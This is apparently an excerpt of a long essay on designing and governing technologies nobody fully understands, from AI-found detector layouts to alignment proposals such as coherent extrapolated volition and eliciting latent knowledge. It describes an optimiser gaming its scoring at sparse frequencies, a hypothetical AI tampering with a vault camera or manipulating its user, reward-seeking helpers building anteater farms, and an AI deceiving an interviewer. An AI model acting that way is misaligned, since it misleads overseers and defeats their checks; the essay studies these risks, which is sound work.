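Physicists have recently sought new designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure ripples in space-time from events such as collisions of black holes. In the American detector LIGO, laser beams travel along two four-kilometre arms, and a passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a program called Urania that searches for better detector layouts. Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and other optical parts, then gradually adjusts numbers such as each mirror's transparency. A mirror that lets all the light through is equivalent to no mirror, so these adjustments can turn one layout into another. The program scored the results with software that simulates detectors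 and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

Urania found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same task. The best design for observing the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. It could detect them 4.1 times as far away, and so across a volume of space about 4.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 69 times as large.

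The search also found designs that scored well because of gaps in its test. When the researchers scored the designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The researchers also found that some simplified designs would have unacceptable noise from heat in the mirrors, so they had to run the optimisation again with longer distances between the mirrors.

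In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said that the AI's first designs were incomprehensible. He said he would have called one of the cleaned-up versions ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team needed months to understand it. The design sends light round an extra three-kilometre ring, probably to reduce quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

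These are still results from a simulator. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's laboratory, lists sources of noise that the search has yet to include, such as earthquakes, other ground vibration, and the instruments that keep the mirrors aligned. It also lists laser noise, although the paper says the search took that into account. Some parts would also have to be accurate to about 0.1%. In newer work, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) speed up the search with a neural network that imitates the simulator, then check the resulting designs in the simulator itself.

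Like a program that checks mathematical proofs, a simulator can assess a design nobody understands, but its assessment is only as good as its description of the world. Thompson had the opposite problem, because his test included every physical effect, known or unknown, but only in one chip. The next step for the detectors is to build one, and a smaller case is encouraging. Krenn's group had earlier used software to design a tabletop experiment that links particles of light that have never interacted. Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong, but Quanta Magazine reports that a team in China built it in 2024 and that it worked.

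### Too early to know, too late to change

Krenn and colleagues say their approach suits problems with a huge number of possible designs, a reliable simulator and a well-defined objective. A government deciding whether to welcome a new technology usually has neither such a simulator nor such an objective.

David Collingridge described the difficulty of controlling new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned an early British commission on the motor car that thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

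Suppose a new kind of packaging will do harm worth 100 each generation. In its second year, replacing it would cost 10, but the chance that anybody has noticed the harm is only one in ten. Thirty years later everyone knows about the harm, but factories and shops now depend on the packaging and replacing it would cost 500. A government that looks one generation ahead will keep the packaging. So people's continued use of a technology is poor evidence that they were right to adopt it.

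Waiting helps little, because many of the facts emerge only through use. Collingridge advised people to stop trying to forecast everything and to prefer technologies whose faults are easy to find and correct. For instance, a country might build several small power stations one after another instead of a single large one, so that it can learn from the first. This is sensible advice, but people can misjudge how easily they will be able to reverse a decision. Early motorists probably didn't expect that whole suburbs would be built where nobody could live without a car.

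### The ventilator and the definition of death

A technology can also change the standard by which people judge it. During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen had medical students squeeze rubber bags for weeks to push air into the lungs of patients who couldn't breathe. Machines soon took over. Until then, breathing, heartbeat and brain activity had always ended within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered most. In 1959, the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients on ventilators whose hearts were beating although their brains seemed to have stopped working for good.

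In 1968, a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors count such patients as dead. It cited the burden on families and hospitals, and the controversy that the old definition could cause when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Most countries have since accepted some version of the idea.

This makes it hard to judge the ventilator by the standards of the people who introduced it. If a hospital in 1960 had 100 patients on ventilators, and 10 of them had permanently lost all brain function, it was keeping 100 people alive by the old definition of death and 90 by the new one. A forecaster in 1950 could have predicted every medical fact correctly without knowing which number people would later use.

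Philosophers such as Tsjalling Swierstra call this kind of development *technomoral change*. It need not mean that people's judgement was corrupted. Nobody had needed to apply the old standard to a beating heart in a body without a working brain, and people who thought about the new case may have discovered what they had cared about all along. But the committee's mention of organs somewhat supports the suspicion that convenience played a part. People also still disagree about the new definition. In 2013, doctors in California declared a girl called Jahi McMath dead, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that definition. Her heart went on beating there until 2018.

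In this case people can at least state both standards and compare them. A technology that changed people's values so gradually that nobody remembered the earlier ones would be more worrying, because everyone would then approve of the result, and their approval would be little evidence that it was good.

### Technologies that nobody can picture

So far the people affected have mostly known that they were using a technology. *Noumenal Technology* (Nordmann, 2005) is about technologies that work unnoticed in the background. The term comes from Immanuel Kant, who used *noumena* for things as they are in themselves, apart from how we experience them. Nordmann calls a technology *noumenal* when people can't perceive or picture its presence and action, so that for them it is much like an uncontrolled part of nature.

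Nordmann distinguishes technologies that people can't understand from those they simply haven't learned about. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that a tram passenger needn't know what makes the tram move, because she can count on its behaviour and could look up the rest. Nordmann's main example of a technology that people can't understand is genetically modified food. A farmer can see that her yields have gone up, but nobody who eats the crop can tell where the altered genes go next or what they do there, and reading about genetics only makes this seem stranger. Nordmann thinks that people who deliberately intervene in the world have a duty to form some picture of what they are doing, and that they can't fulfil this duty with these technologies.

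Nordmann concedes that people who think the altered genes do nothing further will not find genetically modified food uncanny. That is a large concession, because it means that whether a technology is noumenal depends partly on what people believe about it. Being unable to picture something is also weak evidence that it is dangerous. Few of the patients in CAST could have pictured what the drugs did to their heart cells, and nobody had to picture it for the trial to show that the drugs were killing people. Nordmann's worry seems more serious once a technology has spread everywhere, because researchers then have no untreated group for comparison and people who dislike the risk cannot refuse it.

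### Assessment that does not stop

Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, conclude that no single assessment, however careful, can settle whether to accept such technologies. They first criticise the *precautionary principle*, under which, in its French legal form, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave and irreversible damage. The principle assumes that people know what they are uncertain about and that more research will reduce that uncertainty, but research can uncover complications that nobody suspected. It is also impossible to tell which measures are proportionate to an unknown harm.

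Forecasts also affect the events they predict. If a ministry announces that a technology will cause mass unemployment, workers may retrain and prove the forecast wrong. For this reason, Dupuy and Grinbaum think that society can't predict its own future the way an astronomer predicts an eclipse. They add that people judge some choices by how they turn out. A man who drives home drunk is judged more harshly if he hits a child who happens to be in the road, although he took the same risk either way. A society that develops a powerful technology is in a similar position, because later generations will judge it by results it can't yet know.

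Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend an *ongoing normative assessment*, in which people keep forming a picture of a future attractive enough to want and credible enough to act on, and another of a catastrophe repellent and credible enough to make them prevent it. As people learn more, they should revise both pictures and the norms by which they judge them. As an example, Dupuy and Grinbaum quote the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack was bound to get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't.

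The advice to keep assessing a technology after a decision has been made seems right, and anaesthetists would have found the problem with curare sooner if they had followed it. But the proposal doesn't say how to tell whether a revised norm is better than the old one or has just adapted to what people already have. Assessment is also useful only if somebody can act on the result, and the government in Collingridge's example kept its packaging even though it continued to assess it.

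### New technologies as social experiments

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has tried to make such advice more definite. In a 2016 article he calls a technology *experimental* if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Whoever introduces it is in effect running an experiment on society, so van de Poel asks what would make that experiment acceptable. He adapts the principles that doctors follow in research on patients and arrives at sixteen conditions. The main ones are roughly these:

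- Nobody can get the knowledge in another reasonable way, and there is good reason to expect some benefit.
- The organisers contain the risks, monitor the effects and expand in deliberate steps.
- They are able and willing to change course or stop, and they avoid making people dependent on the technology too soon.
- The people affected know about the experiment, have a say in it and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
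- The organisers protect vulnerable people, share the risks and benefits fairly, and undo any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

A town that tries driverless buses on one route could meet most of these conditions. It could count accidents, ask passengers what they think and go back to the old buses. The town would have to decide what to measure, but nobody would need to understand the software completely. The students improved their wheels under similarly forgiving conditions.

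But some harm can't be undone or compensated for. If a self-spreading genetic change wipes out a species, a payment won't bring it back. And nobody can withdraw from an experiment on the whole atmosphere. Van de Poel's conditions would rightly count heavily against such experiments, but we would then have no way to find out whether the technology would have been good.

Expanding a technology's use in steps only partly helps. If a thousand people use a device and none comes to harm, the risk could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that rate all thousand would escape harm about 5% of the time. If ten million people then adopt the device, it could harm about 30,000 of them. Other effects appear only on a large scale. Dupuy and Grinbaum point out that a complex system can behave predictably until it reaches a tipping point, so a long run of safe small trials may be poor evidence that a large one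 will be safe.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Anaesthesia and aspirin are favourable examples of doing without understanding, because both turned out well. A fairer sample would include practices that doctors trusted and later abandoned. In a 2013 survey of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these, the practice was no better, or was worse, than what it had replaced or than doing less, while 138 supported the practice. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, so this doesn't mean that 40% of medicine is useless, but established use was clearly not much of a guarantee that a practice worked.

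Even that survey could include only failures that somebody had noticed. Suppose people adopt 100 technologies without understanding them. Sixty do good, twenty do harm that people notice, and twenty do harm that nobody notices. If people abandon the ones they know are harmful, 80 will remain in use, and everyone will think well of them all, though a quarter do harm. A historian who counts the known failures will report a rate of 20%, when the true rate is 40%.

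We can't count hidden failures, but a failure is more likely to stay hidden when its harm is delayed and resembles a common problem. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused severe limb defects in roughly 10,000 children. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the defects within a few years because such defects are normally very rare. If the drug had instead made asthma slightly more common thirty years later, it might still be on sale.

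Lists of these cases are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out any useful technology that people refused for lack of an explanation and never tried again. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many of his colleagues rejected the practice, partly because he couldn't convincingly explain why it worked. We know about this mistake because later doctors took up handwashing.

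## Proposals for leaving the judgement to better-informed judges

Semmelweis's colleagues wrongly rejected handwashing, which doctors accepted a few decades later, once they had learned about bacteria. People today may be equally poor judges of the distant future. Several philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed leaving the judgement to people who know more. Those people don't exist yet, so somebody has to predict what they would say or keep the choice open until they can make it.

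### Describing a procedure instead of a result

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed *indirect normativity*, in which people give a powerful AI a procedure for finding out what a good future is instead of telling it themselves. A will can work in the same way. A woman might leave her money to whichever hospital treats the most children in the year she dies. She can't name the hospital when she writes the will, but she has given her executor a way to find it.

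Bostrom's main reason is that people are probably wrong about ethics. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Anyone who built today's favourite theory into a powerful AI might make its errors permanent. Bostrom also thinks an AI with better judgement than ours would make fewer mistakes working out what the procedure implies.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already described the best-known procedure of this kind. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B would not be helping Fred by handing him box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

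Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what everyone would want after four improvements. People would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, so they would notice a simple plan that would now take them another week of thought to find. They would be more like the people they wish they were. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone, so the AI would not count the killing as part of his volition. Finally, people would have matured together, since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

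The AI would then act only where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it hesitate. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred may or may not want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance result as soon as he heard it but find a long-distance one incomprehensible. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should visibly fail instead of guessing.

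Yudkowsky wants advisers we can't understand to find it much easier to veto an action than to command one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This seems sensible for cheesecake, because a veto usually leaves more options open. A veto is less obviously cautious when it could itself cause harm, such as a veto of a vaccine that might lead to deaths.

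Fred can check advice about the diamond by opening the box, but nobody could check a long-distance result like this or tell it from an error in the AI's calculations. Yudkowsky says that we should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks that different precautions apply to AI systems, but people would need very good evidence that an AI was extrapolating correctly before they believed the same claim from it.

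Bostrom also considered telling an AI to do what is morally right. This would give no weight to people's selfish wishes, but morality might require a sacrifice that hardly anyone would accept, such as converting all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. He suggested that the AI could instead choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that people's extrapolated volition favours.

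### Getting an AI to report what it knows

An AI that followed Yudkowsky's procedure would have to make one very large extrapolation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, divides the extrapolation into many small ones. This scheme works only if people can find out what an AI knows about the near future, which is already difficult.

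*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each series of actions it could take, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. The paper's title refers to getting the AI to report such facts.

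People can train the AI only on questions they can answer themselves. This training might produce what Christiano and colleagues call a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer that a person watching the camera would give. The two give the same answers unless the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then nobody can correct the wrong answer. The report describes several ways to favour the translator but does not claim that any of them works in every case.

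For Christiano and colleagues, a direct translator would need to give reliable answers only to *narrow* questions, which already mean something to the person asking and would have clear answers for anyone who knew what was happening. "Is the diamond still on its stand?" is a narrow question, while "How good will the year 3000 be?" is not.

In one of their borderline examples, Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from *miasma*, or bad air, and who have an AI that knows about viruses. The AI does not have to teach them about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and someone asks whether there was miasma, it should ideally say yes, because something at the party made them ill in the way that people blame on miasma. If a poisoner had used the guest list to choose victims, it should say no, even though the pattern of illness looked the same. Christiano and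 colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy, because the idea of miasma is too crude to settle every case.

In another example, an AI creates a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has defined which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the AI need not say whether this is one. But people can ask why the object looks like a strawberry. It may have come from a plant, which grew from an earlier plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Or the AI may have to answer that something happened which people can't understand. People can therefore ask for a strawberry with an ordinary history without defining a strawberry.

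The same questions apply to people who look happy on camera. They may look happy because they are safe and well fed, or because someone has replaced them with actors. The air conditioner example shows that an unfamiliar cause is not always a bad sign. According to Christiano and colleagues, narrow questions should be enough to distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who only look safe.

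### A chain of delegates

Narrow questions can't settle what the far future should be like, so Christiano and colleagues propose to use them to choose a judge. Suppose that Ines wants an AI to choose between several actions. Leaving out chance, the scheme works like this:

1. The AI predicts the worlds that might result, many of which contain a version of Ines as she would be 24 hours later. She asks whether each version has eaten, is unhurt and so on, and picks the one she would most like to judge for her. She can pick somebody else if she expects to die or thinks that person is wiser.
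2. The AI predicts whom this delegate would pick, using the same kind of questions.
3. It repeats this many times. Later delegates have had longer to learn, so they gradually come to understand things that Ines doesn't.
4. It predicts how much the last delegate would like each action it could take today, and takes the one that delegate likes best.

Ines never has to judge anything beyond the next day. She also doesn't have to wait for the delegates, because the AI predicts their choices before it acts. The AI can't predict in detail what people will want in a thousand years, but Christiano and colleagues think it doesn't need to, because it can predict that they will want to be alive and to have some power over their future. It can therefore keep people safe, gather resources for them and ask them later what they want.

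These proposals rest on four assumptions. The first is that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy enough for the AI to do while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence. The second is that people are content for AI systems to provide the basics and otherwise mostly wait until humans have worked out what is good. The third is that the AI can reason about what people want and will say, and the fourth is that people are basically reasonable. The first assumption seems the most demanding when several powerful AI systems compete. A plan to gain influence for humanity could also do a lot of harm if the AI misunderstood what people wanted, or if Ines's rivals had an AI with a similar plan.

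A small chance of error in choosing each delegate could also add up. If each handover independently goes right 99 times in 100, the chance that all the handovers in a chain of 100 go right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To raise this to 95%, each handover would have to go right about 99.95% of the time. A century of daily handovers would involve more than 36,000. For an even chance that all of them go right, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 53,000.

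The calculation assumes that no delegate ever corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that a delegate who has gone wrong has a 9% chance of choosing a successor who is back on course. In the long run, the chain will be on course

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90% of the time.

So the scheme depends more on people still being able to recognise their errors than on their avoiding every one. Someone who has gone hungry will notice, but someone who has joined a cult may choose each successor for being even more devoted to the cult.

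Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the scheme creates the risk. But people who gradually change in ordinary life have friends and critics who change in other ways, and few have a powerful AI acting on their final conclusions.

### Manipulation that nobody would notice

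A deliberate manipulator is more dangerous than random error. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for Ines to watch, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful. No delegate along the way would notice anything wrong, because each is almost the same as the one before.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect narrow questions to expose this. They suggest comparing the futures that look equally good to Ines beforehand. Suppose she has no preference between a thousand advertisements. After watching 999 of them, she would eventually rate a world full of paperclips at −10, and after the marketer's she would rate it at 100. The average is

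(999 × −10 + 100) / 1,000 = −9.89,

so the AI should help her avoid that world. Nobody has to know how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative. It is enough that Ines would reach this conclusion in only a tiny share of the futures that she considers equally good.

The AI itself might also manipulate Ines, since making her easy to please could be simpler than gaining resources for her. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future judge a different one. The AI would then gain nothing by making people satisfied with the future they live in.

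However, people can reach an unusual conclusion without being manipulated. Christiano and colleagues give the example of air. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the average would mostly reflect the conclusions of mad people, and the sane conclusion would look like the exception. They therefore want to give more weight to futures that resemble the conditions humans are adapted to. This helps with air but not with new ideas. Suppose that in 1700 only one book in a thousand would have persuaded a certain merchant that slavery was wrong. Averaging would treat that book like the marketer's advertisement. To tell them apart, someone would have to judge the book's arguments, which the method was meant to avoid.

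Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess, and say it is very unclear whether an AI could answer the necessary questions about what would have happened if other people had acted differently.

### People in the position of ants

Ines can at least choose her first delegate. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a gap in understanding so wide that even this might be impossible. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans. In each, the humans follow a different procedure:

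1. They do only familiar tasks. They build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease. When ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse.
2. They seek a reward. They feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants.
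3. They study freely but help the ants only in familiar ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it.
4. They only give information. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease to them.
5. They may act on theories that ants can't understand, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop a drug against the fungus.
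6. They protect certain concepts and may change everything else. The ant hill is sacred, so the ants stay on Earth while humans fill other planets with laboratories to keep them safe.
7. They set up a council to decide what ants would want if they understood more. After much controversy, it decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly.

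The council's method is similar to extrapolating Fred's volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. This is an extreme case of Rosati's objection that a fully informed person may be a stranger to the actual one. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' view.

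The other memoirs are less worrying for humans than for ants. Unlike ants, people can ask for protection from whatever might kill them, including causes they have never heard of, just as the tenth-century observer could ask for a cool house. Restricting helpers to familiar or recognisable actions fails the ants largely because they have no idea of disease and so can't specify the result they need. But specifying a result doesn't prevent something like the anteater farms, because a system can meet a specification in a way nobody wanted. It also doesn't help people decide what to want from possibilities they can't conceive of, which was the council's problem.

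Conitzer asks why so many talented researchers work on methods that fail in his stories, and suggests that they may have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. The most important possibility is that AI will not get very far ahead of us. It might understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

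He thinks it implausible that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, since humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI could let people keep up, but only if nothing important is permanently beyond them. As evidence against this, he says physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. This is weak evidence, because physicists can use the theory very successfully without finding it intuitive. Unlike ants, people can also check some results they don't understand, such as a proof in Lean. Neither point shows how far these abilities will extend, so the comparison with ants is still a useful warning about the extreme case.

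Conitzer also considers AI systems that are ahead of us only in certain ways. One might be able to engineer a deadly organism but understand many other things worse than we do. Another might imitate people very effectively without much understanding. A third might be able to build an AI more powerful than itself. A fourth might surpass us in everything except knowing what it is like to be human. He thinks existing research may help with systems like these. He says some of his scenarios might not be so bad, and that people could decide to settle for a safe planet and miss the rest of the universe.

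Conitzer adds that if there are facts about right and wrong, people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI, since it would be more likely than they are to discover them. But they might not like what it discovered. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

### When a person's wiser selves disagree

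Even someone with an excellent adviser has to decide which version of herself should count as wiser. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He had long thought this was probably the best account of value, but he came to doubt that it gives people a single standard with real authority.

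One problem is that different ways of idealising the same person may lead to different values. Suppose Nadia eats meat and is uneasy about it. One idealised Nadia spends ten years on a farm and then studies philosophy, and concludes that raising animals kindly is good for everyone. Another studies philosophy first, can't bear the farm when she gets there, and concludes that killing animals is wrong. Both know the same facts and reason equally well. If Nadia's values are whatever her idealised self would value, she still doesn't know which of these two selves that is.

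Nadia could ask which process of idealisation she would choose if she were wiser, but each of the two wiser Nadias might recommend the process that produced her. She could instead choose using the values she has now, but then those values would settle part of the question that her idealised self was supposed to answer.

One reply is that any careful process would reach the same result. Mathematicians who learn geometry in a different order end up accepting the same theorems. Nadia's values might converge in the same way, but nobody has tested this, and *On the limits of idealized values* treats such agreement as a strong empirical assumption.

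Another reply is to rely only on what the different versions agree about. If every wiser Nadia thinks that cramped cages are wrong, Nadia can give up eggs from caged hens without settling the questions they disagree about. Yudkowsky's procedure is similar in that it does not act on wishes with too much spread. This is a good way to rule out the worst choices, but it may not answer the question she asked.

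She could also improve her judgement in small steps. A version of her who has slept well and read both sides is an obvious improvement, and that version can choose the next step. This is the chain of delegates again, and it means she doesn't have to start by comparing versions of herself who are very different from who she is now. But two equally reasonable first steps could still lead to different final versions of her.

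Carlsmith responds that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and have to create themselves, often here and now. Nadia can still listen to the wiser versions of herself, but she has to decide how much authority to give them. He imagines an immensely enhanced version of himself, "galaxy Joe", and asks whether he would rather create galaxy Joe's favourite world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seem a fairly safe bet to him because he can see their appeal himself. This is a strong reason to prefer them if he can't tell whether galaxy Joe is wise or has gone astray. The reason would be much weaker if he had good evidence that galaxy Joe is wise, just as a child who can't see the appeal of romantic love would be wrong to dismiss it.

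### Postponing the judgement

People could also wait for wiser judges to exist instead of predicting what they would conclude. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out which future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He and others call this the *long reflection*. Unlike Ines's delegates, the people taking part would exist and could object to conclusions reached in their name. Conitzer also mentions a long period of reflection as one way to find reasonably good solutions, if people can avoid a race to build superintelligent AI.

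It may be hard to stop everyone from acting during the reflection. If one country starts to settle other planets while the rest are still thinking, it may decide the question for all of them. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing this would take something like a very strong world government. Such a government could itself be the irreversible mistake, for example if its leaders kept finding reasons to extend the reflection.

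The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a looser aim than the long reflection. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he wants people to stop pursuing a narrow picture of the best future and work towards *viatopia*, a temporary state of society from which it can guide itself to a nearly best future. People might reach this state through the process of a long reflection, or while markets, science and politics carry on much as usual. *Better Futures* lists space governance and collective decision-making among the areas for practical work.

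A simple example shows when keeping options open helps. Suppose there are 20 equally plausible pictures of the best future and only one is right. If people commit themselves to one now, they have a 5% chance of being right. Suppose instead that they reach a state from which 15 of the 20 futures are still possible, and that later judges will identify the right one 60% of the time if it is among them. The chance of success is then

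15/20 × 0.6 = 45%.

But if the later judges can only guess among the 15, the chance is 15/20 × 1/15 = 5%, the same as before.

To recognise viatopia, people would have to judge which futures are still reachable from it, including futures nobody has thought of. They can look for partial signs of how close a society is. It is probably further from viatopia if a dictator can't be removed, if a single accident could kill everyone, or if nobody may criticise the official view of the good life. Avoiding these conditions would be worthwhile on almost any view of the future, which is a big advantage over choosing one of the 20 pictures today. But a society could pass all these tests and still have lost the ability to care about something important, just as a person can give up poetry and stop missing it.

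### Whether people can control what they don't understand

Waiting for better judges is less useful if machines become too advanced for any human judge to follow. *What Success Might Look Like*, a scenario from the newsletter Working Through AI, describes a world where people stay in charge anyway. It classes coherent extrapolated volition as a "semi-static" target, because people set the procedure once and the AI follows it forever. It argues instead for a target that people can always change, even when an AI is convinced it already knows what they want.

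In one scenario, Alice heads a company with a superintelligent AI and can't understand the details of what the company does. Her assistant Bob, a copy of the AI, spends the night turning the AI's research into models and demonstrations. She questions him for hours and then makes the main decisions. She only needs to know how the AI's results affect the parts of the world she recognises, not how it achieves them, much as people can tell that a washing machine is broken without knowing how to make one.

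People in Alice's position can give instructions at the wrong level of detail. In one comic sketch, clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. They should have told him what they wanted the drawing to achieve. When Alice can't judge a result by its effects, she and Bob have to change the question until she can.

This is often enough, as randomised trials have shown for drugs whose workings nobody could explain. But Alice mostly sees the effects that Bob shows her. Another character, Charlie, interviews AI systems and gives them feedback, and *What Success Might Look Like* accepts that he would not catch one that meant to deceive him. Other AI systems would almost certainly catch it, as long as the arrangement was working. Alice's control therefore depends on machines checking other machines she doesn't understand. If they all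 shared a flaw, her dashboard might still look normal. The scenario also assumes that people have solved various technical and political problems, so it describes a goal but isn't evidence that people could reach it.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) are much less willing to separate control from understanding. They imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains why. People would be right to use its vaccines, but nobody could say why they worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. They argue that a society in this position doesn't govern itself, because "what we do not understand we cannot contest or correct".

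This is too strong if taken literally, because the CAST investigators could reject two heart drugs without knowing why they were dangerous. But repairing something often takes more understanding than rejecting it. Alice could order her company to stop building an underground data centre if its heat was drying up a river, but she couldn't say how to build a better one or object to an effect that nobody had thought to measure.

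The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that has passed its trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with anaesthesia. They would record the treatment as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it. They also don't expect every person to understand everything. They think it is enough for the knowledge to be spread among people who can question one another and teach their successors, like the engineers who together understand an aircraft. On this view, the problem in Alice's world is that nobody understands the company's research, and Alice wouldn't need to understand it herself if others did.

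Heidari and Mohseni also object to letting an AI choose people's goals, even if it knows their values perfectly. If an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would still not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. The same objection applies to coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's AI would take account of how people influence one another as they mature, but citizens would not have taken part in the debates it predicts.

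The objection is convincing when people can be asked. Someone who knows exactly what her husband would order in a restaurant should still let him order. But if he were unconscious in hospital, she would be right to tell the doctors what he would want. People who will live in a thousand years can't vote today, so they are more like the husband in hospital. That is a reason to predict what they will want when a decision can't wait, and to leave them as many decisions as possible.

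People can ask how much understanding a particular decision requires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system should state in writing why they understand enough to make that decision. They have to cover the system and its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision that way. For each, they give evidence that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

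Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that having to justify their understanding led them to change the design of the system as well as the safety argument. They devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether passing would lead to better decisions.

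Such a test would suit Alice. Before approving the data centre, she could predict how the river would respond to a dry summer, and engineers who don't work for her could check her prediction against records from similar sites. Her list of what she doesn't understand would be harder to check, because it can include only the gaps that she or someone else has noticed.
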